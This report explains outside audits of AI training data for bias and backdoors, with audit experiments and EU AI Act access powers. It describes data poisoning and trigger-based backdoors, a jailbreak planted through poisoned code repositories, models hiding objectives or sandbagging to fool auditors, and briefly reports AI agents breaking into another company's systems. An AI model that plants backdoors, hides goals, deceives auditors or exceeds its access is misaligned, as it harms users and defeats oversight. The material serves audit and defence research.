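# Third-party access to training data for auditing AI systems for bias and backdoors

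## What training-data audits are and what they look for

In a training-data audit, someone outside the company that built an AI system examines the examples the system learned from. The auditor may be a regulator, a certifier, an academic researcher, an expert working for a court, or a firm that the company hires. Auditors look in particular for bias and backdoors. Bias is a systematic difference in how the data or the model treats groups of people, where that difference can lead to unfair results. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular signal is present. An attacker can plant one by slipping examples into the training data. Companies seldom open their data to such checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of the most capable AI systems rely on public information and on products anyone can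 use.

### How a model learns from examples

Take a hiring classifier, a small program that sorts job applications into "interview" and "reject". Its developer starts with, say, 20,000 old applications in a table. Each row holds an applicant's years of experience, qualifications and postcode, and the last column holds the decision a manager once took, which is the label. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters, that turns a row into a score. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, describe the procedure, known as supervised learning: an algorithm takes labelled examples and minimises a loss function, which measures how wrong the predictions are. With n examples, inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, the algorithm looks for the parameters θ that make

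(1/n) · Σ ℓ( f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ )

as small as possible. Here f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's score for an applicant and ℓ is the penalty for missing the label. The formula has no term for whether a label was fair, or honest.

The developer keeps some rows back from training. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines training, validation and testing data separately (European Commission, *Article 3*). The developer uses training data to fit the model's learnable parameters. Validation data help the developer choose settings that training does not adjust, such as how long to train, so that the model neither memorises its examples nor learns too little from them. Testing data are used for an independent evaluation before the system goes on sale. If the test rows come from the same old applications as the training rows, good test results are weak evidence of fairness, because the same managers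 labelled both. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testing data can reinforce a dataset's biases.

Training data also differ from the records created once a system is in use. In a lawsuit over Workday's hiring software, the company offered training data, apparently the material from which one component had learned to represent skills. According to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), such material helps show what the model learned from. To calculate whether the software rejected one group disproportionately, the plaintiffs would need to know who applied, what scores they received and who advanced.

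A large language model learns by the same principle from far more material, in stages that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. During pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and other content, much of it from the internet. The algorithm hides part of the text, typically the next word, and the model learns to predict it, so nobody needs to write labels. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. The developer then fine-tunes it on smaller, more specific datasets, such as example answers to questions or people's judgments of which of two replies is better.

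One auditor can look through a table of 20,000 applications in a few weeks, but a pretraining dataset often contains trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), too many for one person to read. Different companies may also handle different stages of training, so a firm that fine-tunes someone else's base model may never have seen the pretraining data and could not show it to an auditor.

### How bias gets into data

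Auditors must choose among several metrics to measure bias. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) uses the demographic parity gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If the hiring classifier recommends 40 of every 100 men for interview and 25 of every 100 women, the gap is 0.15.

Other measures can lead to a different conclusion about the same system. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool used in the US criminal justice system to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, meaning that it more often wrongly rated them as likely to reoffend. The developer answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. *Towards Auditing AI Systems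 in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports that an auditing tool confirmed both claims. The two sides used different definitions of fairness, so more data would not have settled the disagreement.

Some bias arises when a group is underrepresented in the training data. If only 50 of the 20,000 applications come from people over sixty, errors on those 50 barely change the average loss, so training will settle on parameters that fit the other applicants. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that language models tend to perform worse in languages that make up a smaller share of the training data than English does.

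Prejudiced labels bias a model even when every group is well represented in the data. Suppose a hiring model's labels are the past decisions of managers who rejected women they would have interviewed had they been men. A model that fits those decisions closely will also discriminate against women. For a language model, people's ratings of its replies serve as the labels. Casper and colleagues point out that knowing how the raters are unrepresentative can help an auditor decide which social biases to look for.

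Deleting the column for gender or ethnicity does not remove bias, because other columns can act as proxies. Postcodes correlate with ethnicity where neighbourhoods are segregated, and first names usually indicate gender. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a bias in credit scoring by language models that tests missed when they changed only the explicit gender words in the input, but found when they used masculine and feminine names instead. Testers cannot list every word that hints at gender. An auditor with access to the training data can at least measure how well the remaining columns predict the deleted one, if someone kept a record of it.

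### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means placing examples in the training data in order to change what the model learns. For example, someone could paste a small white square into the corner of a few hundred photographs of dogs, label them "cat" and add them to the training set of an image classifier. The trained model would still tell cats from dogs as well as it would have without them, except that it would label a dog "cat" when the photograph had a white square in the corner. The square is the trigger, and the behaviour it switches on is the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues add that a trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, since otherwise users would notice the odd answers.

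A backdoor is stored in the same parameters as everything else the model has learned, so auditors can't find it by looking for a suspicious line of code. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, write that poisoned examples can leave "no obvious fingerprints in the final system". They also cite a case from outside the laboratory. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get past the model's safety restrictions.

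Bias and backdoors require different searches. Bias of the sort described above is a property of the whole dataset and shows up in averages, so a random sample of one per cent may be enough to detect it. A backdoor can depend on very few examples (250 documents in one set of experiments), and the same sample would contain two or three of them, with nothing to distinguish them from the rest. Even if the dataset is clean, the model may not be, since an attacker who controls the training code or the parameters can install a backdoor without changing the data.

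### What an auditor may see

Casper and colleagues classify audits by what the auditor can access. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs and read outputs, as any customer could. White-box access lets the auditor fine-tune the model and inspect its parameters (also called weights) and internal activity. Grey-box access falls between the two, for instance when the auditor also sees the probabilities behind each answer. Outside-the-box access covers training data, source code, documentation, logs and the company's own test results. It is separate from the other three, so an auditor can have complete white-box access without seeing any training data.

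In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish four increasing levels of access to training data. Documentation describes the data and where they came from without showing them. Membership access lets an auditor submit a document and learn whether the dataset contains it. Subset access provides a portion of the data or some samples, and full access provides everything. Most disclosure laws require only documentation. Shen and colleagues object that an outsider can hardly check a description without the data it describes, because querying a model cannot reveal, for example, whether the people in the dataset gave their consent.

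A model can be called "open" even if its training data are private. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, while open data means that the developer has also published the training examples. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, find no single agreed meaning of "open source". The most influential definition, from the Open Source Initiative, requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system, but only "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data rather than the data themselves. DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and described its training methods but kept the data private. The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, has released fully open source models, and the medical-AI researchers at MIT who built the model Boltz-1 also published its training data. An open-weight release therefore gives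 any auditor white-box access to the model, but may give them no information about the data.

### Who audits, and under what kind of law

Much of the law on this subject is risk-based, so duties grow with the harm a system could do. The EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It bans some practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, and imposes transparency duties on certain other systems, as the chapter list of White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) shows. A hiring classifier is high-risk, while a spam filter would normally face few duties or none. General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, have separate rules because nobody can list all their uses in advance. Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name. The European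 Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to simplify how the rules take effect.

This law creates or names several of the third parties who may want to see training data. A notified body is an officially designated independent certifier that checks whether a product meets the requirements before it is sold. A market surveillance authority is a national body that determines whether a system already on the market breaks the rules and what the provider must correct. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Their legal powers over data differ a good deal.

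Other auditors have no official role. Academic researchers and civil society groups usually look for harms that a company has missed or kept quiet about, and they typically have black-box access, according to Vadlamani and colleagues. A hired audit firm checks the company's own claims, usually with grey-box access on agreed terms. Court experts look for evidence on one disputed point, such as whether software turned away older applicants, and they see what the parties hand over or the judge orders disclosed.

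### Why companies refuse

Goyal and colleagues describe auditors asking for more access and companies resisting, citing trade secrets and privacy. A recent inquiry illustrates the terms that can result. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

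Companies have a commercial reason to keep training data secret, since choosing, cleaning and mixing it is expensive work that a rival could copy. When California passed a law requiring developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, Elon Musk's company xAI sued. In its complaint, xAI called datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law (1)* (2025). The law is a mild test of that argument because it requires only high-level summaries, as Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. A judge declined to suspend the law while the case continues and faulted xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law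 (1)* (2026).

Privacy and security are different kinds of reasons to limit access, because a leak would partly harm people outside the company. Training data can contain personal information about people who never dealt with the company, and each additional copy could be stolen. Banerjee and Aarne argue for keeping the methods that filter poisoned data secret, since an attacker who understands a filter can write examples that get past it.

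Companies have less incentive to disclose copyright concerns than any other reason for withholding training data. Meta said it withheld the mix of data behind its Llama 2 model "for competitive reasons", but thirteen authors who sued the company for copyright infringement alleged that it was trying to avoid scrutiny of its use of copyrighted work.

The strength of these reasons depends on who is asking. Trade secrecy is a good argument against publishing a dataset but a much weaker one against showing it to a single auditor under a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, but observe that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors and potential buyers on such terms. A confidentiality agreement gives less protection to a company that fears copyright claims if the auditor is serving as an expert in the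 copyright lawsuit. The privacy objection is strongest in a bias audit, where the auditor may need to know the ethnicity or health of the people in the data to compare how the system treats them.

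## Deciding which audit questions need the training data

A company that wants to keep its training data secret will ask why an auditor needs it, and often the auditor doesn't. An auditor can find out whether a hiring classifier recommends fewer women than men for interview by sending it applications and counting its recommendations. But this test won't show whether any of the 20,000 past applications used to train the classifier came from people over sixty.

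One way to sort audit questions is to imagine that the provider had reached exactly the same parameters from a different dataset. The model would behave identically, so the answers to questions about its behaviour would be the same, and an auditor does not strictly need the training data to answer them. The answers to questions about what caused the behaviour, or who supplied the training examples, could change, so querying the model cannot settle them. By this test, a backdoor is a property of the model. An auditor could in principle find one by querying, but only by hitting on the trigger, and the training data may be the only practical place to look for that trigger.

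Training data alone are not enough to audit a model's behaviour. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that one dataset can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness, depending on the architecture, the learning algorithm and the settings. They conclude that any meaningful audit needs at least black-box access to the finished model. This is true for audits of behaviour, but an audit of the data themselves may need no model at all.

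| Question | Least access the auditor needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system treat groups differently? | Black-box access, with enough queries for each group | Why it does so |
| Why does it treat them differently? | Black-box access, the training data, and the training code and settings | Whether a repair would work, until someone retrains the model |
| Was a group missing from the data? | A random sample of the training data that records group membership | How the model treats that group |
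| Is there a backdoor? | Black-box access to confirm a suspected trigger; the training data as well to search for an unknown one | Whether there are others |
| Who put it there? | The training data, records of where each part came from, and logs of who changed them | Whether the person meant to do harm |

### The 2024 case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in 2024, when outside audits of the leading systems were voluntary and consisted mostly of queries. Some companies wanted to keep audits limited in this way. Google had told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

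Casper and colleagues objected that an AI system accepts too many possible inputs to test them all. Queries can reveal faults but can't prove a system has none, and ordinary test sets miss backdoors in particular. The choice of queries also reflects what the auditor already suspects. A company that knows the test in advance can correct the answers to it without fixing the underlying fault. Because the auditor sees only the final output, they can't study the model separately from any filter that screens its inputs or replies.

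An auditor who has the weights can calculate, rather than guess, which change to an input would most affect the output, and can fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that its developer tried to suppress. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who examined widely used training datasets and found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked, to show what access to the data adds.

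Their paper surveys what each kind of access makes possible, but it does not measure how much more an auditor finds with one kind than with another. Several later experiments set out to measure this.

### Trading access against queries and computing power

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published a comparison based on simulated auditors. Each auditor is a small neural network, called a probe, that estimates the answer from the information the audit allows. The researchers varied the level of access to the model, the number of queries, and the size of the probe, which represented computing power. Access ranged from the prediction alone, to the raw score behind it, to the internal activity of successive layers.

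The second resource, which they call "data", consists of the auditor's queries and the model's replies. None of their auditors saw the model's training data, and the paper mentions access to it only as something others could study by the same method.

For the fairness task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data. They varied the demographic parity gap widely by adding a loss term that rewarded it in some models and penalised it in others. The probe estimated the gap from a classifier's replies to between 4 and 100 queries. Access to the classifier's internal layers reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. An improvement of 0.01 hardly matters if the true gap is 0.15, as in the hiring example,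 but an improvement of 0.10 can decide whether the auditor reports a problem.

The explanation is statistical. An auditor can calculate the gap from the model's outputs alone, so the main obstacle is sampling error. With n₁ and n₂ queries for two groups whose interview rates are p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the estimated gap is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

If the interview rates for two groups are 40% and 25%, 50 queries per group estimate the 0.15 gap with a standard error of about 0.09, more than half the gap. About 1,070 queries per group reduce the standard error to 0.02. The auditor needs realistic applications to send, but they don't have to come from the training set. Under New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of hiring software, auditors must use records of the tool's actual use and may use test data only when there are too few of those records,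 as Cen and Alur explain.

Access mattered much more when the developer might answer dishonestly. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to flip the decision and still look plausible. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a random dishonest reply as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A probe that saw only predictions stayed at about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added another 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model. An auditor who distrusts the replies therefore can't make up for missing access by asking more questions.

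The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models, versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were trained on transcripts in which some replies came from a model instructed to deceive. Access to one hidden layer raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The auditor could also use more transcripts to compensate for less access. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer scored 0.90, almost as much as one with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer (0.92). With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the score was 0.98. Goyal and colleagues plot such trade-offs as level curves, each joining the combinations of access, queries and computing power that give the same audit quality. An auditor could use these curves to negotiate, for example by accepting a larger query allowance from a company that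 refuses to reveal internal activity.

I would not write any of these exchange rates into a regulation, and nor do the results invite it.

With only the reply text, scores ranged from 0.78 on Mistral to 0.91 on Gemma, so a rule that works for one model may not work for another. Probes with full access and the most transcripts averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. The level curves show the best of 64 runs on the test set, which inflates the scores.

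### What auditors now find by querying

Two other experiments from 2026 suggest that queries reveal more than they did in 2024, now that AI agents can do the querying. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to show one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to confess it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best black-box tool, in which a second model wrote many passages for the target to continue as plain text, raised that to 58.0%. No white-box tool did as well. None of the tools gave the agent any training data, so the benchmark doesn't test whether access to it would help.

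Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, planted one flaw, such as underestimating risk for one subgroup, in each of 24 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times through queries alone and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. In a separate test on two unflawed neural networks, access to the weights barely improved its descriptions of them. However, the planted flaws were large, and the prompt named the three kinds of problem to report. Of the problems Astra reported that a program could check, 15% were false alarms.

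This experiment also shows that an audit of the training data alone can miss flaws. Liu and Yang added each of the 24 flaws to the output of a finished model and left the training data unchanged, so an auditor with the whole dataset but no model would have found none of them.

Querying a model works less well when someone has trained it to fool the auditor. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which auditors judged whether each of five models was deliberately underperforming. Auditors who could see inside the models, but not their training data, were right about only one, and about two once they could also train the models.

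### Questions about the data themselves

An auditor may need only part of the dataset to establish that a group is missing. If a random sample of 1,000 rows contains no applicants over sixty, the auditor can be about 95% confident that they make up less than 0.3% of the data. Querying the model can't replace that sample, because a model that scores older applicants badly may have seen too few of them or may have learned from managers who rejected them unfairly.

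Explaining why a model treats two groups differently takes more than querying it. In the stroke experiment, Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unflawed models, and Liu and Yang tested them on patients who had joined the trial later. Only 11% of the relationships held, compared with 33% of those that had first passed a check against the training data. A model can thus treat two groups differently because of noise in its training set, and an auditor who only queries the model will accurately describe the difference without learning that noise caused it.

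The cause may also lie outside the data. Cen and Alur note that around 2017 Facebook gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like" when it ranked posts, which amplified emotional content. An auditor would have needed to see the training procedure to notice that choice. To prove that some feature of the data caused a difference, an auditor would have to change that feature, retrain the model and compare the results. This takes little computation for a hiring classifier but a great deal for a large language model.

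Finding the culprit behind a backdoor requires the data and their history. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, work through an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant, built on another company's model, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. Someone may have poisoned the fine-tuning data, but a corrupted document store, malicious instructions in a prompt or an update to the model could have the same effect. The firm has its logs and prompts, and an outside regulator sees only inputs and outputs. Only the model's provider can test whether poisoned examples are to blame. (Dehghantanha and Homayoun count training data as part of white-box access, which Casper and colleagues do not.)

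An auditor who finds a poisoned example still doesn't know who wrote it, and has to trace it to a supplier, a website or an employee. Approval emails, request tickets and decision logs could help, and Brundage and colleagues include them among the material that an audit may call for.

### Separating the value of the data from that of the weights

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, describes an auditing game in which teams tried to discover a language model's hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with the weights and the training data found it, while the team that could only query the model did not.

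This is good evidence for deeper access, but it doesn't show what the training data contributed, because the successful team had both the data and the weights and the unsuccessful one had neither. Testing the value of the data itself would require one team with only the weights and another with only the data and the ability to query the model. The game also doesn't measure false alarms. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) note in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* that its teams faced a model that was in fact misaligned, whereas an ordinary auditor doesn't know whether anything is wrong.

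In their own experiment, Egler and colleagues tested access to data and access to the model separately, using the case of customers who fine-tune a company's model to remove its safeguards. They gave an AI agent 13 fine-tuned models, eight from known attacks and five harmless, and ran 20 audits of each model with each set of tools. The table shows the share of audits of the attack models that raised an alarm when the threshold allowed false alarms in 1% of audits of the harmless models.

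| What the agent could use | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Queries to the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% |
| The fine-tuning data | 23.1% |
| The data and queries | 20.3% |
| All tools, including summaries of the whole dataset and safety tests adapted to the suspected attack | 56.2% |

Queries alone failed because many of these models behave normally until a user phrases a request in a particular way, for example in a code or with a trigger. The agent could learn the code or trigger from the training examples and then try it on the model. Adding plain queries to the data did not help at this threshold, and a persistent auditor can also coax bad answers out of a harmless model. More computing power did help. When a second agent reviewed ten audits that used data and queries, the detection rate with no false alarms rose from 5.6% to 49.4%. Each threshold is based on only 100 audits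 of harmless models, so small differences between the rows mean little. The agent never saw the weights, so their separate value remains unmeasured.

Reading even a short dataset may not show an auditor how it will change a model. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built fine-tuning sets of about 150 examples, many of which look ordinary. Each set changes a model's behaviour in some way unrelated to the examples. They asked 21 machine-learning researchers which of eight behaviours a set would cause. In 63% of trials, the researchers chose a behaviour that the set did cause, compared with 50% for random guessing and 86% for a leading AI model. When only the behaviour that the set was designed to produce counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the AI model 57%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. An auditor with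 the fine-tuned model could have tested for all eight behaviours directly.

### Choosing what to ask for

The evidence supports a fairly simple rule:

- Ask for more queries when the question is how the system treats people and the replies are trustworthy. The standard error gives the number. If the company may be doctoring the replies, ask for the model's internal activity instead.
- Ask for the training data when the question is about their contents, such as whether a group is missing. A random sample will do for common patterns, but a search for a few planted examples needs the whole set, and tracing them needs the records of their origin.
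- Ask for both when the task is to explain a difference between groups or to find a backdoor. For a difference, start with queries, which show whether there is anything to explain. For a backdoor, start with the data, which may suggest a trigger to try.

Brundage and colleagues add that the depth of access should depend on the particular audit and how much assurance it has to provide. The remedy also matters. A regulator deciding only whether a hiring tool may stay on the market needs to know how the tool treats applicants, and can leave the provider to find the cause. A regulator who intends to order a specific repair has to know whether the provider should collect more applications from older people or correct the labels on the applications it already has.

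## Access for regulators and certifiers under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, public authorities can demand the training data behind a high-risk system from its provider. Independent certifiers can do the same for the small share of these systems that need a certificate. The authorities' power took effect on 2 August 2026, but the rules on data quality start in December 2027 at the earliest, so an authority that examines a dataset before then has almost no legal standard to judge it by.

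### The standard the data must meet

The main rules on data are in *Article 10* of the amended Act, which the European Commission publishes online. The provider of a high-risk system must have suitable practices for collecting and preparing its data, including labelling and cleaning. It must know where the data came from and, for personal data, why they were first collected. It must also state its assumptions about what the data measure and assess whether it has enough of them. The provider must examine the data for biases that are likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps against any it finds. It must also identify gaps in the data that prevent it from complying with the Act.

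Article 10 also requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, given the system's intended purpose. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people the system will be used on, and must reflect the place and setting in which it will be used.

Article 10 sets no minimum share for any group, so an authority assessing the hiring dataset, in which 50 of the 20,000 applicants are over sixty, would have to compare it with the people who will apply through the system. If 8% of those people are over sixty, a representative dataset of the same size would contain about 1,600 of them. The provider may meet the standard with a combination of datasets, so it could keep the original table and add another of older applicants. The duty to formulate assumptions helps auditors challenge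 prejudiced labels. If a provider writes that its labels measure suitability for the job, an auditor can object that they only record whom managers chose to interview.

Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, covers data poisoning. It requires the technical solutions for a high-risk system to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data or the pre-trained components that go into a model (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). Because this is a duty to take precautions, one poisoned example does not prove a breach, nor does a clean dataset prove that the provider checked for poisoning. The article mainly concerns attacks by unauthorised outsiders, so it is poorly suited to a backdoor that the provider planted itself. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial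 Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings both in Article 15 and in the corresponding duty for the most capable general-purpose models.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements. A high-risk AI system that meets them also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the manufacturer's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers Article 15's requirements. The July 2026 amendments wrote this rule into the AI Act itself. An auditor looking for poisoned data may therefore receive a declaration about the security of the whole product.

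### Who may ask, and for what

| Who asks | What they can demand | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | Documentation and the full training, validation and testing data of a high-risk system (Article 74(12)) | The access is relevant and limited to what the authority's tasks require |
| Market surveillance authority | Source code (Article 74(13)) | The code is necessary, and checks based on data and documentation have proved insufficient or run out |
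| Notified body | The same datasets (Annex VII, point 4.3) | The access is relevant and necessary, and the system is one that a notified body assesses |
| Notified body | The model and its parameters (Annex VII, point 4.5) | All other reasonable means have failed |
| AI Office, for the AI systems it supervises | Everything a market surveillance authority can demand, plus orders to preserve data (Article 75a) | A formal decision, if the demand for information is to be binding |
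| Equality body or other fundamental-rights authority | Information and documentation under the Act (Article 77) | The body needs them for its mandate and asks through the market surveillance authority |
| Commission, through the AI Office, for general-purpose models | Documents and other information (Article 91); access to the model (Article 92) | The information is necessary to assess compliance; access to the model requires further grounds |

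Academic researchers, journalists and the people whom a system has judged do not appear in the table, because these articles give them no access.

### Data before source code

The broadest of these powers is in the European Commission's *Article 74*. Providers must give a market surveillance authority full access to the datasets used to develop a high-risk system, where appropriate through a remote connection with security safeguards. This is the highest level of access in Shen and colleagues' scheme. Source code is harder to obtain because the authority must give reasons and first try tests and audits based on the data and documentation, and the code must be necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

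The Act treats training data as ordinary evidence and source code as a last resort, although companies often describe their datasets as among their most valuable secrets. This order makes sense for a bias audit, since auditors can find missing groups and prejudiced labels by examining the data. It is less suitable for detecting a backdoor that an attacker installed through the training code, because the authority must show that data and documentation are not enough before it can see the code.

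The authority that requests access depends on the sector. It is normally the body that already oversees the product for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and the financial supervisor for a bank's credit scoring. For AI in policing, migration and the courts, countries must choose their data protection authority or another authority that meets the same legal conditions. No such rule covers hiring, so each country designates a body.

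Trade secrecy alone does not justify refusing access to training data. Article 78 of the Act requires authorities and notified bodies to protect the trade secrets and intellectual property in what they receive (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*). They may request only the data they need, and must secure the data and delete them afterwards (*Article 78 confidentiality*). In *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, Margoni and King (2026) argue that the Act's transparency rules generally direct sensitive information to narrower audiences under a duty of confidence.

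A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that Article 78 favours companies. A regulator must show that disclosure is "strictly necessary", which the Act does not define, while a company can often obstruct access just by asserting confidentiality, according to the post. The wording of Article 74(12) only partly supports this argument, because it contains no exception for trade secrets, whereas the notified body's access to model parameters is expressly subject to trade-secret law. The post was also a prediction, since it appeared a year before the power took effect.

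A provider has a better chance of resisting a request by arguing that the authority doesn't need all the data. It can reasonably object to handing over all 20,000 rows when a random sample would answer the question, but not when the authority is looking for a few planted examples. The authority will be in a stronger position in any court challenge if it has explained in its request which question it is investigating and why a smaller disclosure would not answer it.

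### What a certifier can do with the data

Annex VII of the AI Act sets out how a notified body examines a system. The provider submits the technical documentation, and the notified body can get full access to the training, validation and testing data on nearly the same terms as a market surveillance authority. The notified body may ask for more evidence or more tests, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can ask for the model and its parameters only after all other reasonable means have failed.

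Testing a system independently may require data that the provider does not have. If a scanner's training images all come from three hospitals, for example, a test set from the same hospitals would not show how it performs elsewhere. In its position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects its members to need access to manufacturers' datasets in line with EU data protection law and, if necessary, independent, well-documented datasets for further testing.

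Under Annex VII, if a system fails the requirement on training data, the notified body refuses the certificate and explains what is wrong with the data. The provider must then retrain the system before applying again. Better documentation or a filter on the system's outputs would not be enough.

After certification, the notified body carries out periodic audits and may run further tests. The provider must give it access to the premises where the system is developed and tell it about planned changes that could affect compliance. The July 2026 amendments extend the rules on inspecting premises and on periodic audits to AI in regulated products, which the rules on data access and retraining already covered.

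### Why most high-risk systems never meet a certifier

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas in which AI systems can be high-risk. For seven of them, including education, employment, credit and policing, Article 43 prescribes "internal control", which means the provider checks its own quality management, documentation and development process against the requirements. No notified body takes part, so nobody outside the company has to look at a hiring classifier's training data before the classifier goes on sale.

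The eighth area is biometrics, such as recognising faces. A provider may assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards, the official European technical standards for meeting the Act's requirements, or common specifications, which the Commission can issue instead. If neither exists, or the provider has applied a standard only in part, it must have a notified body assess the system. The standards are late, and if they are still missing when the rules take effect and the Commission has issued no specifications, outside assessment of biometric systems will be compulsory. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

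AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the law for that product. Many medical devices need an outside certificate, so a notified body will examine their AI as well. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council amended the Act to clarify that an AI component does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use a notified body. A manufacturer that the product law allows to rely on harmonised standards instead can still do so, provided that it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. The amendments also moved machinery out of this part of the Act. They instruct the Commission to specify by August 2027 where product laws already give equivalent protection, so that it can limit duties such as those in Article 10.

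The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without new legislation from Parliament and Council. Under Article 43, it must consider how well self-assessment limits the risks and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Capacity is an obstacle because a certifier that has to examine training data needs statisticians as well as people who can review quality-management documents. But under self-assessment, the company that checks for bias is also the one that would have to pay for retraining. Until outside assessment is extended to hiring systems, the market surveillance authority will usually be the first outsider able to demand their data, though it may never use that power.

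### The AI Office as market surveillance authority

The July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office sole supervision of some AI systems as well as of general-purpose models. It now supervises systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or another company in the same group, and AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include regulated products, critical infrastructure and certain systems from police forces and banks. For example, the AI Office is responsible for a hiring assistant that the developer of a large language model builds on its own model and sells, but a national authority is responsible if a start-up builds a similar assistant on that model.

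For the systems it supervises, the AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority, including access to datasets under Article 74(12). Article 75a lets it make a demand by simple request or by formal decision. A company may decline to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. A formal decision obliges the company to answer, and the AI Office can impose a penalty for each day of delay, of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or worldwide annual turnover.

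The Office can also inspect a company's premises in the EU, examine data on any medium, take copies, seal records and question staff. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive but can't review whether the inspection is necessary. The power to order a company to retain data may matter even more for an audit of training data, because pipelines overwrite old versions of datasets and an auditor who receives only the current version can't tell what the model was trained on.

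Article 75a also allows the AI Office to appoint independent experts and auditors, so an academic or a specialist firm could see a provider's training data under a duty of confidentiality. The AI Office may use what it collects under this article only for the purposes of the AI Act, which gives some reassurance to companies worried about copyright suits.

### Equality bodies must go through another authority

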